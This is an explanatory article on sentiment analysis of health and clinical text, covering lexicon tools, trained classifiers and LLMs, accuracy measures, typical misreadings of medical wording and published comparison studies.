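# Sentiment analysis in health and medicine: how patient and clinical text is misread, and how to test the tools

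## What sentiment analysis is and where health care uses it

Sentiment analysis uses software to label a piece of text as positive, negative or neutral, or to assign it a score or an emotion. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and some authors call it opinion mining. Businesses have long used it on customer reviews. Health care adopted it more slowly, and uses it on text such as comments about hospital stays, messages to doctors, nurses' notes and posts in support forums.

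Sentiment analysis tools usually output polarity, which is whether a word, sentence or document is positive, negative or neutral. "The ward was filthy" has negative polarity, and "I attended on Tuesday" is neutral. Emotion labels are more specific, so "I'm terrified of the scan" would be labelled fear rather than just negative. The review *Sentiment Analysis in Health and Well-Being* (Zunic, Corcoran and Spasic, 2020) describes a research competition in which 24 teams built software to tag sentences from 1,319 suicide notes with sixteen labels, including guilt, hopelessness, love and thankfulness. Aspect-based sentiment analysis gives each thing mentioned its own label. Given "The nurses were lovely but I waited five hours", it returns positive for nurses and negative for waiting time. A tool that allows only one label for the whole comment must either call it mixed or miss one of the two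 opinions.

The method has roots in the 1990s, and two early papers show how reviews shaped it. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), Turney sorted 410 reviews of cars, banks, films and travel destinations into recommended and not recommended, according to whether their phrases were more closely associated with the word "excellent" or the word "poor". The program was right 74 percent of the time on average, ranging from 66 percent for films to 84 percent for cars. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan chose film reviews because the reviewers' star ratings made it unnecessary to label the texts by hand. They tested on 700 positive and 700 negative reviews and did not study unbalanced collections.

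A film reviewer states an opinion and records it in a star rating, whereas a discharge summary has no rating and mostly describes a patient's condition. *Sentiment analysis of clinical narratives* (Denecke and Reichenpfader, 2023) gives the example "the tumor is malignant", which is a negative judgment about someone's health but expresses no emotion. Patients' own writing is also hard to score. A person with a chronic illness may need to keep symptoms under control to live well, but naming those symptoms lowers the sentiment score. Zunic and colleagues found average accuracy of around 80 percent in health studies, against well over 90 percent for film reviews. They could not tell how much of the gap was due to the language, because the film studies used newer methods and had far more labelled data.

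### Three kinds of tool

The oldest and simplest kind of sentiment analysis uses a lexicon, a list of words with polarity values fixed in advance. The software looks up the words in a text and combines their values into a score. VADER, a free lexicon-based tool widely used in health research, returns a number from −1 to 1 and adjusts for features such as negation, capital letters and exclamation marks. Lexicons are inexpensive, need no training data and let anyone see why a text got its score, but they contain few medical terms. Zunic and colleagues compared general lexicons with a standard catalogue of more than 11 million medical terms, and even the lexicon with the best coverage included well under 1 percent of them.

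A classifier learns from labelled text instead of using a fixed word list. People label a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and the software learns which features of the text go with which label. Older classifiers count words, while newer ones start from a model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and adjust it on the labelled examples. How well a classifier works depends on where its examples came from. In *Leveraging AI to Drive Timely Improvements in Patient Experience Feedback*, Khanbhai and colleagues (2025) took a classifier built on adult inpatient comments and tried it in other care settings. It did worse in some of them because patients there used different words, but improved after further coding and testing.

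The third kind is a large language model (LLM), a general text model that can be instructed in plain words. The user writes something like "label this comment positive, negative or neutral", and the model answers without any training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot use. *Public perceptions of AI in healthcare* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, used the model DeepSeek in this way and gave it the preceding comment as context. *Exploiting survey and online patient experience comments in general practice* (Norman, Storset and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on Norwegian comments about family doctors, using four labels (positive, negative, mixed and neutral). The trained BERT-type model labelled 88 percent of the test comments correctly and the zero-shot LLM 73 percent. The LLM was a Norwegian model of modest size, tested with one prompt. Data protection rules kept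 the team from sending patients' comments to commercial LLMs, so the study did not show how the strongest models would have done.

Research has moved quickly toward the newer kinds. Zunic and colleagues, searching in January 2019, found almost no deep learning in 86 studies. Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Sentiment analysis in public health*, reviewed 83 studies published from 2020 to early 2025. They counted LLMs in 24, older machine learning in 15, other deep learning in nine and lexicons in four. Lexicons remain common, however, in studies of text from health services (see the counts below).

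### Four uses, in research and in routine service

Much of this research does not involve a health service. Twitter was the most common single source in both of those reviews, and social media as a whole was the largest category. Health care itself has four main uses for sentiment analysis, which differ in who writes the text and what can happen after software scores it.

Comments and complaints are the closest to product reviews. Patients and relatives write them for the organisation to read. The sentiment scores go to managers or a patient-experience team and may lead to changes in a service, such as appointment booking or waiting rooms. England produces a lot of this text. The Strategy Unit's *Project background and roadmap* notes that National Health Service (NHS) providers have had to collect written comments through the Friends and Family Test, a short patient survey, since 2013. *The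 Use of Natural Language Processing to Interpret Unstructured Patient Feedback* (Feizollah, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies of software applied to such feedback. Of these, 32 used sentiment analysis, including 11 that used VADER. Few of the studies described concrete changes in practice, and the reviewers saw little evidence of use in clinical settings.

Some health services use sentiment analysis routinely, though a review built mainly on journal articles could easily miss this. A tool from Imperial College London scores Friends and Family Test comments in nine NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Imperial College London's *Scale, Spread and Embed patient experience tool* lists five more organisations testing it. According to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Analysis of Patient Feedback Forms Leads to Improved Operational Delivery* (2025), the tool processes 6,000 comments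 in 15 minutes, a job that takes staff four days. These figures come from the institutions behind the tool and measure its speed and spread, not whether it improves care.

Patients send portal messages to a clinic through its secure website or app. Medical assistants or care coordinators typically see the messages first and then pass them to a physician (*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, 2026). A sentiment score could change the order in which staff answer, or who answers, but so far the work is mostly research. In *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout*, Baxter, Radha Saseendrakumar and colleagues (2022) ran VADER on 1.45 million messages received by 609 physicians in San Diego to test whether hostile messages were associated with burnout. They found no association, and the scores were not used in patient care.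 As of 2024, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* reported no widespread system for automatically sorting messages by urgency, which is a different task from judging their tone.

In clinical notes, a nurse or doctor writes about the patient. Denecke and Reichenpfader found 29 studies of sentiment analysis on such notes from 2015 to October 2022. Most researchers used the sentiment scores for prediction, most often of death in hospital or within 28 days, but also of readmission or suicide risk. A clinician who saw such a prediction might watch a patient more closely or delay a discharge. In practice, researchers were the main audience, since most of the studies were experiments outside daily care and none was a clinical trial showing a benefit to patients. Fifteen studies relied on lexicons alone. Only six created their own sentiment labels, which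 could be used to check the scores.

Signs of mental illness can appear in any of these texts, and also in public posts or on a crisis line. A score for these signs may lead someone to contact the writer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, has used software to look for them in routine service. Its Veterans Signals programme checks feedback for key words or a tone of voice that suggests risk, and alerts responders in real time (Route Fifty, *AI-based ‘listening’ helps VA monitor vets’ mental health*, 2020). In 2024, officials were still applying AI to free-text survey answers and credited it with more targeted help (Nextgov, *VA is already using AI to identify and assist veterans in crisis*, 2024). The department's current tools all refer veterans in crisis to trained professionals, and any intervention remains voluntary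 (Nextgov, *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions*, 2025). A planned analysis of the language and sound of crisis-line calls had not yet gone into service in early 2026 (Nextgov, *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*, 2026).

### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers judge a tool against a reference standard, a set of labels usually assigned by trained people. Suppose trained readers label ten of 100 hospital comments as negative, and a tool then labels the same 100.

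| | Readers: negative | Readers: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: negative | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tool: not negative | 7 | 87 | 94 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The tool's labels match the readers' on 90 of the 100 comments (3 negative and 87 not negative), so its accuracy is 90 percent. But it misses seven of the ten negative comments, and a program that labeled every comment "not negative" would be just as accurate.

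Other measures show the failure. Sensitivity, which computing papers call recall, is the share of true cases the tool flags, here 3 of 10, or 30 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 87 of 90, or 97 percent. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged comments that really are negative, here 3 of 6, or 50 percent. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is, and falls when true cases are rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.38, which many papers would print as 38 percent.

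Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The readers call 10 percent of comments negative and the tool 6 percent, so if both labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree on about 85 comments in 100. They actually agree on 90. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, roughly 5 out of 15, or 0.32. The program that labels everything "not negative" has a kappa of zero.

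The remaining two measures need the tool's underlying scores, which the table leaves out. AUROC is the chance that the tool ranks a random case above a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Ten negative and 90 other comments make 900 pairs. If the negative comment has the more negative score in 720 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. A tool with that AUROC can still miss seven of the ten negative comments, because AUROC measures the ranking and the misses depend on where someone sets the cut-off. Calibration applies to scores presented as probabilities. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 20 comments a 30 percent chance of being negative, about six of them should be negative. VADER's scale from −1 to 1 is not a probability, so a score of −0.3 does not mean a 30 percent chance that the comment is negative.

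Real data are often as lopsided as the example. VADER put only about 3 percent of the San Diego patients' messages in the negative class. If that is near the truth, a program that never answered "negative" would be 97 percent accurate on them. For *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes*, Morsy, Peters and colleagues (2026) had people label 165 hospital notes, and always answering "neutral" would have been right 60 percent of the time. In the Norwegian comparison, the trained model was 93 percent accurate on a random sample of online reviews, which happened to contain no neutral ones. Its accuracy fell to 77 percent on a sample with 50 comments from each of the four categories, and its F1 for neutral comments was 44 percent. The zero-shot LLM was 73 percent accurate on the survey comments, but its F1 for mixed ones was 7 percent.

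Balancing the test set also distorts results. *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events* (Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues, 2023) used equal numbers of portal messages that were and were not followed by such an event within 30 days. Its best model had an AUROC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 56 percent and a positive predictive value of 64 percent. The positive predictive value would be far lower in an ordinary inbox, where a much smaller share of messages precede such an event.

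Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues found that accuracy was nonetheless the most commonly reported measure in their 83 studies, and that few researchers had tested a tool on independent data from another time, place or population. Averages of F1 also need careful reading. Zunic and colleagues put the average for health text below 60 percent in their abstract, but the 32 scores they list average 61.5 percent. Eighteen of those scores come from the suicide-note competition, which used sixteen labels, and average about 52 percent. The other fourteen average about 74 percent, close to what Zunic and colleagues report for reviews of services.

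## How software scores a medical sentence and why it misreads it

Many of the errors behind such accuracy figures come from how the software calculates a label. Lexicons, trained classifiers and LLMs each do this differently. An eight-word sentence from a hospital note shows how the oldest method, the lexicon, goes wrong.

### Lexicons: adding up words

The simplest lexicon method adds up the values of the positive words in a text, adds up the values of the negative words, and takes the positive share:

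score = P / (P + |N|)

P is the positive total and N is the negative total. The bars remove the minus sign. The score runs from 0, when every matched word is negative, to 1, when every matched word is positive. Words missing from the lexicon do not count.

The Opinion lexicon, which the computer scientists Minqing Hu and Bing Liu built for work on customer reviews, gives each of its roughly 6,800 words a value of plus or minus one. The GitHub user mkulakowski2 posted a public copy, *Opinion Lexicon*, in 2012. In the sentence "Patient reports pain; abdomen soft, right lung clear", the words "patient", "soft", "right" and "clear" are on the positive list and "pain" is on the negative one. P is therefore 4, N is −1, and the score is 4/5, or 0.80.

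That score is high for someone in pain, and two of the four positive matches are accidental. The lexicon lists "patient" as a virtue and "right" as a synonym for "correct". "Soft" and "clear" do describe reassuring findings here, but the lexicon includes them because reviewers use them to praise products such as fabrics and screens. A nurse in a hurry might write the same facts as "Pt c/o pain, abd soft, R lung clear". Only "soft", "clear" and "pain" then match, so the score falls to 2/3, or 0.67, although the patient's condition is the same.

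"Biopsy negative" usually means that the laboratory found no cancer, but it scores 0, the worst possible result, because "negative" is the only word that matches. "No further deterioration" also scores 0, because "deterioration" is on the negative list, "no" is on neither list, and the formula does not reverse a word's value. Bad news can also score well. The positive list in mkulakowski2's copy includes "positive", "progressive", "breathlessness", "effusion" and "tender", so "biopsy positive" and "progressive breathlessness" both score a perfect 1. So do "abdomen soft" and "abdomen tender", although tenderness can be a sign of a serious problem.

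Pattern and TextBlob, two free Python packages common in health research, average word scores instead of calculating a share. Each word in their lexicon has a polarity from −1 to 1, and a text's score is the mean polarity of the words that match. A comment with one word rated 0.8 and one rated −0.2 scores 0.3, even if it also contains two hundred unlisted words. TextBlob uses Pattern's implementation. Tom De Smedt, Pattern's author, explained in a reply to *Is there a way to improve the existing sentiment analysis?* (2015) that an algorithm on top of the word list handles negation, intensity and emoticons. The code quoted in *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* treats "no", "not", "n't" and "never" as negations.

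VADER has the most elaborate rules of the three. Its lexicon has about 7,500 entries, which ten people rated from −4 to 4. According to vaderSentiment, the package's own description, "good" is worth 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The version in Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* then adjusts each value by its surroundings:

- A booster such as "very" strengthens the next sentiment word by 0.293, and a dampener such as "slightly" weakens it by the same amount. The effect shrinks a little with distance.
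- Capital letters add 0.733 to a word's strength, provided that the rest of the text is not all in capitals.
- A negation word among the three words before a sentiment word multiplies its value by −0.74.
- The word "but" halves every value before it and multiplies every value after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total.

VADER adds up the results and converts the total, S, to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula S / √(S² + 15). In "The nurses were great but the food was horrible", it weakens "great" to 1.55 and strengthens "horrible" to −3.75, which gives a total of −2.2 and a final score of −0.49.

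Whether −0.49 counts as negative depends on the cut-offs. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives −0.5 and 0.5 as typical values, which makes the comment neutral, but it would be negative under the −0.1 and 0.1 used in a 2025 study of lung patients' posts. With the wider cut-offs, even "The food was good" is neutral, because its raw score of 1.9 becomes 0.44 after scaling. Long notes tend to score near the ends of the scale, which was designed for short posts, because the scores of matched words are added together. Ten matched words worth 1.9 each, with no negative words among them, produce 0.98.

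Some of these rules fail on clinical shorthand. VADER's negation list includes "not", "never" and "without" but not a plain "no", so it reverses the value of "pain" in "without pain" but not in "no pain". The rule checks only the three words before the sentiment word, so it misses the "not" in "did not report any chest pain", which comes four words before "pain". It also misses the "none" in "PAIN: none", so VADER scores the note as pain, with added emphasis because of the capitals.

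### Classifiers and LLMs: learning from text

Training adjusts a classifier's internal weights until the label that people chose for each example gets a high probability. For a new text, the model computes one raw score per label and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Raw scores of 2.0 for negative, 1.0 for neutral and 0.1 for positive become probabilities of 66, 24 and 10 percent, and the software reports "negative".

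A classifier trained on enough pathology reports could learn that "negative" next to "biopsy" goes with good news, while one trained on film reviews probably would not. The labels on the training texts also affect what a classifier learns. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) trained one version of BioBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical text, on 143,903 tweets about Covid-19 that other software had labelled. The classifier could therefore have learned that software's mistakes.

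The prompt for an LLM contains an instruction and the text to be labelled, and can also include definitions or labelled examples. The model generates the label word by word with some randomness, so the same comment can get different labels on different runs. The labels also depend on the prompt's wording. A prompt that defines "neutral" as "no emotion" will produce different counts from one that defines it as "no clear lean either way".

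An LLM can also rate its certainty, but that rating is generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right. Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to rate their certainty from 0 to 1. The reasoning model o3's ratings rose with its accuracy when the prompt included a few labelled examples. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini gave high ratings to nearly everything, so their ratings are useless for picking out the comments that a person should check.

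### Where the reading goes wrong

The worked sentences contain three types of failure: the wrong sense of a word ("right"), abbreviations ("Pt", "R") and negation ("no further deterioration"). Wrong senses are common and hard to remove. Lu, Meaney and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Applicability of Existing Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis Techniques*, scored 20,455 short assessments of trainee family doctors in Toronto with three general lexicons, including the Opinion lexicon. Between 28 and 35 percent of the lexicon words that occurred in the assessments were ambiguous in a medical setting. Deleting these words helped but left far fewer matches to count. In the section on trainees' strengths, the five most frequent negative words in one lexicon matched 4,597 times before the deletions, and the five most frequent afterwards matched 519 times.

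Even so, some errors remained. "Thorough history, complete pertinent negatives" got a negative score, although it praises a trainee for recording the relevant symptoms that the patient did not have. Its only word from the Opinion lexicon is "negatives".

Low coverage is itself a problem. If a score is based on only three matched words out of sixty, a few misread words can decide the result, and the output does not show this unless the software reports the matches. The obvious remedy is a lexicon or model built for clinical text.

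A subtler failure is to mistake a fact, such as "the tumor is malignant", for an attitude. The notes at the top of the Opinion lexicon include a warning that an opinion word can appear in a sentence that expresses no opinion. Classifiers make the same mistake. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), a study of how language models answer medical questions, a sentiment model labelled 82 percent of one set of answers "very negative". The study attributed this to evasive and uncertain wording rather than emotional content. Caution is normal in medical writing, so a tool that makes this mistake would rate a careful doctor's writing as negative.

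Mixed sentiment causes trouble when the software must give a text one label. In the VADER example, a reader who saw only the score of −0.49 would miss the compliment to the nurses. The problem is worse in longer writing, because a patient may thank other forum members, worry about an operation and complain about a clinic in a single post. Aspect-based analysis avoids this, but it has to identify each subject first.

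Software misreads sarcasm and understatement for another reason, which is that the words do not directly express what the writer means. "Great, six hours on a trolley" scores 0.62 in VADER, because "great" is the only word in it that VADER scores. VADER recognises seven idioms, including "yeah right", which it treats as negative, but "under the weather" appears only in a programmer's comment listing idioms to consider for future work. Understatement is a particular problem for the share formula, because "some discomfort" and "agony" each contain one negative word from the Opinion lexicon and both score 0.

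### Six methods on 793,725 hospital notes

Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019), in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*, measured how much such problems matter in real notes. They used 793,725 notes by doctors, nurses, respiratory therapists and other staff, from 41,283 hospitalisations that included intensive care at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The patient died in hospital in 9.8 percent of these admissions. The team pooled each patient's notes by day and computed the share P / (P + |N|) with six methods. Opinion, AFINN and EmoLex only look up words, while Pattern and sentimentr also adjust for words such as "very" and "not". The sixth method, from Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, is a deep-learning model that scores whole sentences and was trained on film reviews.

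Nobody had labelled these notes for tone, so the researchers could not calculate accuracy. Instead, they looked for evidence of construct validity, which means that a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A valid score should cover the vocabulary of the notes, agree with other scores of the same text, change with the patient's condition and help predict what happens next.

Coverage was poor. The median share of words that a lexicon contained ranged from 5.4 to 20.1 percent, depending on the method. Some of that gap is natural, since "the" and "was" have no polarity in any text. The more serious problem was the quality of the matches. These were the ten Opinion words that appeared most often:

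| Word | Value in the lexicon | Appearances | Example from the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | negative | 658,808 | "Pt reports back pain" |
| patient | positive | 588,213 | "I saw and examined the patient" |
| stable | positive | 411,028 | "stable frontal infarct" |
| right | positive | 383,482 | "only moving right arm" |
| clear | positive | 368,261 | "w/o clear evidence of infiltrates" |
| well | positive | 365,899 | "get radiation as well as this decision" |
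| support | positive | 325,814 | "s/p arrest requiring ventilatory support" |
| soft | positive | 290,426 | "possibility of soft tissue pus collection" |
| failure | negative | 268,838 | "R-sided heart failure" |
| bs | negative | 259,638 | "decreased bs on left" |

Several of the positive matches describe serious illness. A frontal infarct is dead brain tissue, and the person who needed "ventilatory support" had just had a cardiac arrest. "Bs" stands for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar, and Weissman and colleagues suspect that it entered the lexicon as a vulgar term from online reviews of electronics. Some matches were correct, such as "hemodynamically stable", which means that blood pressure and circulation are steady. But "patient" appeared more often than "failure" and "bs" combined, so the score depended partly on how often the staff spelled the word out.

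The six methods also disagreed with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently several scores track the same thing, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect consistency. The three simple lexicons correlated fairly well with each other (0.58 to 0.68, again with a maximum of 1). Pattern and sentimentr correlated at only 0.33, and both were almost unrelated to CoreNLP, at 0.09. On the same notes, the median day was 71 percent positive according to sentimentr and 9 percent positive according to CoreNLP.

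For 48,104 of the patient-days, the nurses had also recorded the patient's own pain ratings. These ratings correlated only weakly with the sentiment scores, and for most methods the notes scored slightly more positive on days of more pain, even though "pain" was the most common matched word. Weissman and colleagues suggest that pain may draw sympathy from staff, or that sympathetic staff may both record higher pain scores and write warmer notes. They could not test either explanation, and the word matches are so noisy that the link may have nothing to do with sympathy.

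A more positive score on a given day went with a lower risk of dying that day for four of the six methods, after adjustment for age, sex, type of unit, other illnesses and severity. AFINN and EmoLex showed no clear link. CoreNLP had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 0.04, but that ratio compares a day of entirely positive notes with a day of entirely negative ones. Half of all days fell between 5 and 14 percent positive, and over that range the same ratio corresponds to roughly 25 percent lower odds of death. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.55.

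The team also ran a harder test, predicting death in hospital from first-day information with and without the sentiment score. In logistic regression, which adds up the weighted effects of each factor, AUROC stayed at 0.81 with any of the six sentiment methods. In random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick up interactions between factors, all six methods raised AUROC from 0.95 to 0.97 or 0.98, and the error of the predicted probabilities fell a little. The scores may therefore contain some information that a simple model cannot use. However, the gain was small compared with the difference between the two kinds of model, and the data came from a single hospital.

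None of this shows that the scores captured what clinicians felt. Notes on a dying patient contain more words such as "failure" and "arrest" whatever the writer's attitude, so a count of those words reflects the illness. Weissman and colleagues concluded that their results were evidence against using the available methods to inform decisions at the bedside.

### What LLMs fix and what they do not

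An LLM processes "biopsy negative" as a phrase and has learned from a great deal of medical writing, so it should make far fewer errors than a lexicon on word senses, abbreviations and negation. Recent tests on health text show a large improvement over lexicons, but they report accuracy by label, not by type of error, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from fewer errors of each type.

In one of the more careful comparisons, Li and colleagues sampled 400 posts from two British online communities, one for people with asthma and one run by the British Lung Foundation, and had five experts label each post positive, neutral or negative. The experts first wrote a codebook with definitions and rules for implicit or mixed feelings, and the same rules went into the GPT models' prompts. On the asthma posts, GPT-4.1, o3 and their smaller "mini" versions matched the experts' majority label 82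 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for VADER and at most 61 percent for BioBERT classifiers trained on tweets. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt helped slightly, raising GPT-4.1 from 83 to 86 percent.

The team also tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, which did about as well as the GPT models on the asthma posts. The published table gives LLaMA, DeepSeek, VADER and TextBlob the same figures for the second community as for the asthma community, so their scores for the second may be unreliable. The GPT figures differ between the two communities.

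Neutral posts remained the weak point:

| Label | GPT models' F1, asthma posts | GPT models' F1, lung foundation posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.90–0.95 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Negative | 0.78–0.81 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.66–0.77 | 0.55–0.58 |

The neutral figures are based on few posts. Working back from the published recall rates gives 41 neutral posts in the first sample and 30 in the second, so two or three different answers would noticeably change the result. The models both missed neutral posts and labelled other posts neutral. On the asthma posts, o3 without examples was nearly always right when it answered "neutral", but it found only half of the neutral posts. On the lung foundation posts, GPT-4.1 found two thirds of the neutral posts, but more than half of its "neutral" answers were wrong.

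Part of the difficulty lies in the task, because no model can agree closely with experts who disagree among themselves. The five experts, who all had doctorates and shared a codebook, agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on the asthma posts and 0.52 on the others. The models agreed with individual experts to a similar degree, which Li and colleagues call expert-level agreement. Their test found no significant difference between model-expert and expert-expert agreement, but it included only ten pairs of experts, so it does not show that the two are equal.

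A second test found a sharper version of the same problem in social media posts. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLAMA-3 posts about heated tobacco products and the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical and other cancers. Of these posts, 1,600 were clearly for or against the product or vaccine, and 400 were neutral. Each model labelled every post twenty times. The researchers then repeatedly drew three of the twenty answers and took the majority, to imitate a small panel of human coders. The table gives the percentage correct, first for the two clear positions and then for neutral posts.

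| Posts | GPT-4 Turbo: clear / neutral | Gemini 1.0 Pro: clear / neutral | LLAMA-3: clear / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, Facebook | 84–93 / 49 | 68–92 / 66 | 92–98 / 31 |
| HPV vaccine, Twitter | 83–90 / 44 | 71–86 / 67 | 90–95 / 39 |
| Heated tobacco, Facebook | 78–80 / 71 | 72–84 / 69 | 89–93 / 33 |
| Heated tobacco, Twitter | 73–74 / 79 | 69–72 / 57 | 83–84 / 42 |

LLAMA-3 was the best of the three on clear positions and the worst on neutral posts in every row. Choosing a model for its accuracy on opinionated posts would therefore have meant choosing the one most likely to find opinions in neutral posts. Kim and colleagues write that accuracy was lower on neutral posts in all cases, but in their figures GPT-4 Turbo did better on neutral tweets about tobacco than on opinionated ones.

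The study provides limited evidence about tone because its labels recorded each post's position on a health question, so an angry post defending the vaccine counted as supportive. The models could also answer "mixed", but the researchers counted balanced posts that present both sides as neutral. Some of the errors may be disagreements about the boundary between those two labels.

The same pattern appears outside health. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) tested LLMs on labeling Turkish text as positive, negative or neutral. Of the LLMs run on the full test set, the best, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, labeled 77 percent of the texts correctly, fewer than Turkish BERT models trained for the task. Neutral texts caused most of the errors, and every model did substantially better without them. Accuracy measured only on positive and negative text is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on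 a hospital's comments or notes, where much of the text is neutral.

Software can also classify too much text as neutral. *CLiVR* (2025), which describes a virtual-reality system in which trainee doctors talk to simulated patients, compared three BERT-type classifiers with four small LLMs: gpt-4o-mini, gemma3, gemma3n and mistral. On labelled test data, gpt-4o-mini and gemma3n scored highest, at 85 percent, and found at least 63 percent of the positive remarks, against 43 to 46 percent for the BERT models. On unlabelled records of what clinicians had said, the seven models classified nearly everything as neutral. The paper treats this as the expected tone of professional talk. That may be right, but without human labels there is no way to tell whether the models simply missed warmth or irritation.

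*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) found that LLMs given only a prompt did not accurately classify the emotional charge of clinicians' notes, even when their training had included medical jargon. Training on labelled clinical examples helped much more than medical knowledge did. The study's preferred model, GatorTron, is smaller than the general LLMs and doesn't need carefully written prompts.

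The newest models named in these tests, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Qwen 3, came out in 2025, and some of the others are at least a year older. No published test appears to cover how well the leading models of late 2026 classify sentiment in health text. Those models are much stronger in general and probably make fewer mistakes with shorthand, negation and sarcasm. It is less clear that they would do much better on neutral posts, where five experts using the same rulebook often chose different labels.

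## Clinical notes: whose feelings the tone reflects and what it predicts

Even if a tool labels every sentence in a hospital note correctly, it can still be unclear what the labels describe. One nurse in a Boston intensive care unit called a patient "pleasant" and "worried about being in the ICU but is comforted by her family". The nurse also recorded a low systolic blood pressure (the upper reading), in the 70s to 90s, and added that the patient was thinking clearly. Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018) printed this excerpt in *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* with its TextBlob score of 0.73 out of a possible 1, which came entirely from the word "pleasant".

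### Four things a note's tone can reflect

The nurse's few lines contain at least four kinds of good or bad news, and a different person or measurement could confirm each.

| What the tone may reflect | Evidence in the nurse's note | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's condition | Low blood pressure, but a clear mind | Measurements, and what happens next |
| The patient's feelings | "worried", "comforted" | The patient, on the day |
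| The clinician's attitude | "pleasant" | The nurse |
| The effect on a patient who reads the note | The whole text | The patient, after reading it |

The patient's mood, the medical findings, the doctor's attitude toward the patient and the note's effect on her can differ, with some positive and others negative. A patient may feel cheerful on the day a scan shows that her cancer has spread, and her doctor may like her, yet the note could frighten her when she reads it.

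Denecke and Reichenpfader use a definition that divides a sentiment into the opinion, its target, the person who holds it and the time. In a product review, the holder is the reviewer. They point out that in a clinical note, the holder and the time are usually clear only from the whole document, because clinicians tend to write in the passive voice. "Patient felt to be declining" could be the view of the nurse, the consultant or the family. Targets in clinical notes include organs, symptoms, risk factors and treatments.

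A review of 29 studies defines sentiment in medical text as a judgment, thought or attitude prompted by an observation about someone's health. It can be rational (a reasoned judgment without emotion) or emotional. This definition covers the patient's condition and the clinician's view of it, but not the text's effect on a reader. The patient's feelings have also had little attention. None of the studies tried to identify specific emotions in notes, although nurses often write down how a patient feels.

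A clinician's feelings about a patient should also be separated from their expectations for the patient's future, because a doctor can be fond of a patient and pessimistic about their prognosis, or the reverse. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* describes earlier psychiatric research that scored clinicians' attitudes to a patient's prognosis, separately for areas such as appearance, thought content and substance use. Such scores are closer to forecasts than to measures of how clinicians feel about the patient.

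### The same notes from three perspectives

Morsy and colleagues tested how much the definition of sentiment affects the labels. They took 16,447 notes on 6,382 patients with depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or an eating disorder from one American hospital database, and used two sections of each record, the summary of the hospital stay and the discharge instructions. Two small LLMs, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B, labelled each note three times, using separate prompts for the general sentiment, the physician's view of the patient's progress, and the emotional impact on a patient reading the note. The table gives the percentage of notes with each label.

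| Who or what labelled the notes | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, general prompt | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-7B, physician prompt | 4 | 93 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-7B, patient prompt | 43 | 46 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B, general prompt | 23 | 65 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, physician prompt | 12 | 83 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, patient prompt | 10 | 71 | 19 |
| VADER | 54 | 1 | 45 |
| Two people, judging for the patient (165 notes) | 4 | 60 | 36 |

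The share of notes that DeepSeek labelled neutral fell from 99 to 46 percent when only the prompt changed. Morsy and colleagues conclude that sentiment in clinical text depends on the reader's perspective and that the prompt may matter more than the choice of model. Their claim that the patient prompt gave a more balanced mix of labels holds only for DeepSeek, since Mistral chose "neutral" more often with the patient prompt than with the general one. A balanced mix also does not show that the labels are accurate. DeepSeek called 43 percent of the notes positive for patients, while the two people who labelled a sample called 4 percent of it positive.

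One of those two people was a clinical expert and the other had no clinical background. They judged each of the 165 notes twice, first on its wording alone and then with the medical facts included. Their kappa was 0.71 for the wording and 0.76 with the facts, which is good agreement for this kind of work. Neither was a patient in the study, and the team could not ask the patients how the notes made them feel because the records have no names.

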